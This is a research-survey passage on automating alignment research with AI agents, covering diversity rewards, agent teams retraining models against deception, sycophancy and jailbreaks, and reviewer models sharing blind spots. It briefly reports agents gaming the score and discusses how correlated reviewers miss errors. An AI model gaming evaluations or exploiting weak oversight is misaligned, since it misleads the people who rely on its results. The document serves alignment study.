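*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests diversity rewards more directly. It introduces MoDA, a method that gives six copies of a model numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each answer for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five answers. An answer earns this bonus only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt.

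The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on general requests and then tested it on two research tasks. In HypoBench, the model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset. In PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a future paper, given earlier ones. "Ideas" is the effective number of different ideas, measured by the Vendi score. The two DARLING rows differ only in their training prompts.

| | HypoBench: ideas | Quality | PreScience: ideas | Quality |
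|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.91 | 4.03 | 1.94 | 4.25 |
| DivPO | 2.30 | 3.89 | 2.41 | 3.96 |
| DARLING, original prompts | 2.34 | 3.73 | 2.21 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 2.48 | 3.44 | 4.73 | 2.33 |
| MoDA | 4.91 | 3.80 | 2.10 | 3.96 |

Every method increased variety and lowered quality on both tasks. MoDA more than doubled the number of ideas on HypoBench with a modest loss of quality, but barely changed that number on PreScience. DARLING's highest variety score came with a very large drop in quality, so many of the extra ideas may have been poor.

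Subject experts need to check MoDA's result on HypoBench. When the model reasoned before answering, the average distance between hypotheses about the same dataset rose from 0.16 to 0.88, where 1 usually means two texts are unrelated. Good hypotheses about the same data should be more similar than that. MoDA also trains on embedding distance, so a large rise in embedding-based measures is expected. A separate classifier, trained to recognise when one answer follows from another, showed a smaller increase, from 0.40 to 0.58.

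The other direct evidence is the Night Science experiment, in which reinforcement learning made a model use a wider range of research paradigms. Nobody carried out the ideas in either case to see whether the extra variety produced more successes.

Several other projects in 2026 train models to propose research, mainly to make the ideas better. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model for biomedical hypotheses. Its developers collected 15,792 records of AI agents doing research, kept 2,397 for training, and gave more weight to the hypotheses that earned more credit. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses later research as its guide, and *TIGER* (2026) uses the taste of individual researchers. Both guides could favour ideas that people would soon have had anyway.

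*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to language models and uses a second model to predict each experiment's result instead of running the experiment. This makes it practical to score many proposals at once, so a developer could reward the model for the best proposal in a group instead of the group's average. But the proposal with the highest predicted score may be the one whose result the second model overestimated most, so the developer would still need to test some of the highest-scoring proposals by running the experiments.

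## Generating hypotheses for alignment research

Alignment researchers need hypotheses about why a model behaves badly, what training would fix it, and how a future model might fail in new ways. They can test some of these hypotheses in an hour but can't test others at all. Fast tests can therefore make up for a narrow range of hypotheses on only some of the field's problems.

### Which alignment ideas researchers can test

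In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, a single measurement shows whether an idea worked, as when researchers train a model to score better on a test of honesty. "Normal science" also relies on experiments, but people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, as in much of the work on how models function internally. In "conceptual research", people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how an AI system might become dangerous and combining many kinds of evidence into a case that a system is safe.

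An abstract theory can still be normal science in this sense if it makes predictions that experiments can check, as relativity did. Ideas can also move between categories. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive its trainers, but they can now test parts of that question on real models.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can check. People have a good record of evaluating such work in other sciences, and companies that want to automate those sciences will have to solve many of the same problems. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and futurists often disagree for decades. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good, much as the experts in *TASTE* disagreed about proposals.

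Mistakes can also be more dangerous in alignment research. A biologist who tests a wrong explanation loses a few days, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes are safe to observe. That could make alignment research harder to automate than research that makes models more capable.

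The value of varied ideas therefore differs across the field. A long list of ideas is much easier to use on problems where results can be scored than in conceptual research, but a missing idea can do more harm in conceptual research. If nobody thinks of a particular way a model could fail, nobody builds a test for it, and good scores on existing tests won't reveal the gap.

### Nine agents working on one score

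In Anthropic's first large experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem whose solutions could be scored. Future models may know more than the people who supervise them. Researchers imitate this by having a small model label the training examples for a larger one. The larger model may learn to copy the small one's mistakes, so the agents were asked to find a training method that makes the larger model perform better.

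The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The "teacher" had 0.5 billion parameters and the "student" had 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S-W}{C-W},$$

where $W$ is the teacher's accuracy, $S$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $C$ is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If $W$ were 60% and $C$ were 80%, a student that reached 70% would score 0.5.

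Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code through a forum. Their best method scored 0.97, and the total cost was about $18,000.

This result doesn't show that people have worse ideas than the agents. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also check their scores as often as they liked, and the best of so many scores is probably somewhat too high. The agents sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

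Several different methods did well. One scored 0.93, partly by finding a pattern inside the student that separates right answers from wrong ones, then trusting the teacher's labels more where they agreed with that pattern. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels matched those of examples the student represents similarly. A third scored 0.68 by training first on the examples the teacher was most confident about. When a problem has several good solutions, agents that try different approaches have more chances of finding one.

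### Giving each agent a different start

Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing two teams of nine agents. In the "directed" team, each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point. One was told to try tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight. The "undirected" team got no such suggestions.

The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the undirected agents all quickly settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

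To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods, including self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), filtering the data, and combining several models. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy $H$, in bits, of the families that the agents were working on. The effective number of families is $2^H$. Nine agents working on nine different families would give 3.17 bits, or 9 effective families. If seven agents worked on self-training and two on filtering, the entropy would be 0.76 bits, or about 1.7 effective families.

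The directed team's ideas stayed varied, while the undirected team's entropy fell quickly as agents converged on a few families of ideas, such as self-training. This measure is coarse, because two agents can filter data in completely different ways and still be counted in the same family. It also doesn't show why the agents converged. They may all have favoured the same idea from the start, or they may have read on the forum that self-training was working and sensibly copied it. Comparing each agent's first idea, before it had read any other agent's results, would help separate these explanations.

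Another test from the same project suggests that shared favourites were at least part of the cause. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Claude had no results to copy, but the pool still leaned heavily towards a few families of ideas, including self-training. Generating more ideas, checking them and having models debate them reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

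Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress than agents that started from vague directions. The pool lacked variety, and many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work, so agents that had committed to them in advance wasted computing on them. Si and colleagues found something similar when people carried out a model's highly rated proposals. Wen and colleagues note that they didn't repeat these development tests at full scale.

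Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer run a quick check before committing to an idea. A vague direction may work well because it changes where an agent starts without fixing the steps that follow.

The directed team may have had an advantage besides variety. Its nine directions came from people who know the field, so the list contained information about what is likely to work. Giving the whole list to every agent in a third team would show how much that information helps by itself. The main comparison also used only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

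### Taste or diversity

People often object that AI models lack research taste, the ability to sense which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues reply that, if only the final results count, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". They note that estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct sounds elegant but may do worse than a simple form of self-training. Anthropic adds that agents able to run many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a person with good taste would have chosen. The hard part of research would then be evaluating ideas rather than coming up with them.

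The experiment supports this for problems like the one it used, where each training run took less than two hours and software scored the result. It provides little evidence about studies that take six months or conceptual claims that have no test. The researchers also used their own taste before the agents began, by picking the starting directions and a problem that Anthropic describes as unusually well suited to automation.

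The methods' high scores didn't always carry over to other settings. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a new mathematics task and 0.47 on a new coding task. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data. It improved results by 0.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

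Anthropic's shorter account describes the method tried at full scale as the agents' most effective. The technical report identifies it as the one based on estimating whether labels are correct, which had scored 0.78, well below the best. A single trial of a weaker method is limited evidence that the agents' ideas fail at full scale. But the researchers think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. If so, a varied set of methods is also useful in new settings, where the method that scored best before may not work.

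### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) widened the test to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to do better on three to five benchmarks at once.

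Before each search, other agents wrote a survey of existing methods. The five agents then proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes each time, and posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, averaged across benchmarks so that leaving even one benchmark unimproved gave a score of zero. Software rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

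The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a measure of success. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten problems. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

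Only the agents could see their results and try again, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports in its announcement that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but that compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a much smaller lead.

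Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents did better when they started from a human idea. They ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that began with none. Agents with a human idea had to try it faithfully first, but could then change or drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both kinds of search did about equally well.

The agents on each team in that experiment shared a single human idea, which wasn't meant to add variety. A further experiment, on jailbreaks, compared seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents shared one, and seven whose five agents each got a different one. The researchers sorted the teams' methods into eight families and measured entropy over eleven consecutive methods at a time.

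Five different ideas gave the search a wider start than one shared idea, at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 families) compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families). The difference disappeared within about twenty methods. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits (1.3 families), so nearly every method came from one family. Their scores were also similar. The teams with no human ideas finished highest, but by too little to rule out chance.

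### Why the two studies can both be right

The April study suggests that starting agents in different places helps, and in that study the resulting variety lasted. The August study found no improvement, but the variety there vanished early, so its result shows only that a short burst of variety at the start didn't help.

The instructions may explain some of this. A vague direction allows dozens of methods, so an agent can keep following it for days. A specific idea is easier to try, compare with the leaderboard and abandon, and the August agents were allowed to do that. To test the effect of lasting variety, researchers could assign each August agent a broad family of methods and require it to stay within that family.

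The problems differed too. The August agents worked on failures that already had well-known remedies, and they could all read the same literature survey. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Settling on a known remedy is sensible if it works, and the agents could still change methods. On two of the ten problems, they switched from fine-tuning to preference training once preference training started to score better.

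Chen and colleagues conclude that how widely the agents explored didn't correlate with how well they did. Their evidence is that variety declined only slightly while the best score so far rose. This is a weak test because the best score so far can never go down. A better test would be to run the same search many times and check whether the more varied runs finish with higher scores.

Keeping agents apart might preserve variety, but they couldn't learn from each other's results. In one test on sycophancy, agents without the shared forum closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% for agents that had it. Repeated runs can differ by more than that, so the effect of removing the forum is uncertain.

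The human ideas also weren't very different from the agents' own. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as to a plain question, and both proposals cited some of the same earlier papers. Human ideas add variety only if the agents wouldn't have tried them anyway, and experienced researchers who know the standard literature may be a poor source of such ideas.

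In another experiment, Chen and colleagues asked agents directly for unusual ideas and let them train a method only if a model with web search rated it as surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score, on a scale of 1 to 100, from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, respectively.

The more novel methods did better than the ordinary ones on the sycophancy benchmarks and matched them on the power-seeking benchmarks. In longer test conversations, however, the novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The results show that agents can produce less conventional methods when software requires it, but one search per problem is too few to tell whether such methods are usually better.

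### When the same models propose and review

In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, asked the questions in the test conversations and judged the answers. In one further experiment, the model under study was also a Claude model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. If all these models misjudged what counts as honest behaviour in the same way, the error could go undetected at every stage.

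Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could happen without any model trying to deceive anyone. Models with the same weights, data or training tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Human reviewers may also miss these mistakes, because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

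Review catches fewer errors when reviewers share the agent's blind spots. Suppose 10% of an agent's papers contain a serious error, and each reviewer misses an error 20% of the time. If reviewers miss errors independently, 2% of papers still have an undetected error after one review and 0.4% after two. Now suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot that the agent and all the reviewers share. Undetected errors then remain in 6% of papers after one review and 5.2% after two, and further reviews can't bring the figure below 5%.

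Shared blind spots are a different problem from low diversity. An agent could propose twenty different tests of honesty that all assume a model's written reasoning shows why it gave its answer. The list would score well for variety, but all twenty tests could fail if that assumption were false. More variety would help only if it included at least one test that didn't depend on the assumption.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), from Arcadia Impact, describes how similar separate projects can be. Teams of Claude agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. Two runs used different Claude models, but without anyone suggesting it, both chose the same statistic as their main evidence: the share of changes to a safety-testing program that were written by Claude. A second run that reaches the same conclusion therefore only weakly confirms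 the first.

That task had no clear measure of success, so a language model graded the work. The project went worse than the other two in the post. After about 150 submissions, the agents had barely changed the substance of their writing. This is only one task, and its instructions fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged poor work. But it is closer to conceptual research than either Anthropic study.

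### What people can still do

People can reduce these risks, even without having better ideas than the agents, by sending agents in different directions, as in April, and by deciding what counts as success. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep doing both in the early stages of automation, and to make most of the difficult judgements about what the results mean.

When agents in August worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks not used to develop it, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. A person overseeing such a project may gain more from adding a different kind of test than from adding another idea.

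However, people can also define the wrong test. Arcadia Impact's researchers found that their measures often failed to capture what they wanted. In their most successful run, the agents reached the top score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and produced a useful result. This suggests that agents can sometimes improve on a person's test. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a test written by an agent would spread to all later research that relies on it.

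Choosing research directions is similarly difficult. Bowkis and colleagues include checking whether research is broad enough among the tasks that people judge badly. A person can see that nine agents are all working on self-training, but will have much more trouble noticing that none of them is working on a danger nobody has described.

Reviewers with different blind spots would help. Arcadia Impact plans to test review agents whose mistakes are less correlated with those of the agents they check. Using models from other companies may not add enough difference, since Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies propose much the same scientific hypotheses. Human specialists probably differ more from the agents, although they share biases with each other and can't read everything that hundreds of agents write.

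Carlsmith suggests automating the testable research first and using it to improve the evaluation of research that is harder to test. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether listening to two models debate helps people reach the right answer, using questions whose answers the experimenters already know. If the debates helped, researchers would have some reason to use them on conceptual questions too. Bowkis and colleagues reply that methods of this kind can't yet combine many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

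They also propose testing agents on research that people finished after the agents' training data ends. This would work well for hypotheses. Researchers could describe a problem as it stood before anyone had solved it, collect explanations from agents and from people, and count how often each group proposed the one that later proved correct. Both Anthropic studies used only post-trained agents, so they can't show whether post-training caused the agents to converge. Including a base model would help show this, and would also be the first real test of the proposal in *Cyborgism* that alignment researchers should get their ideas from base models.
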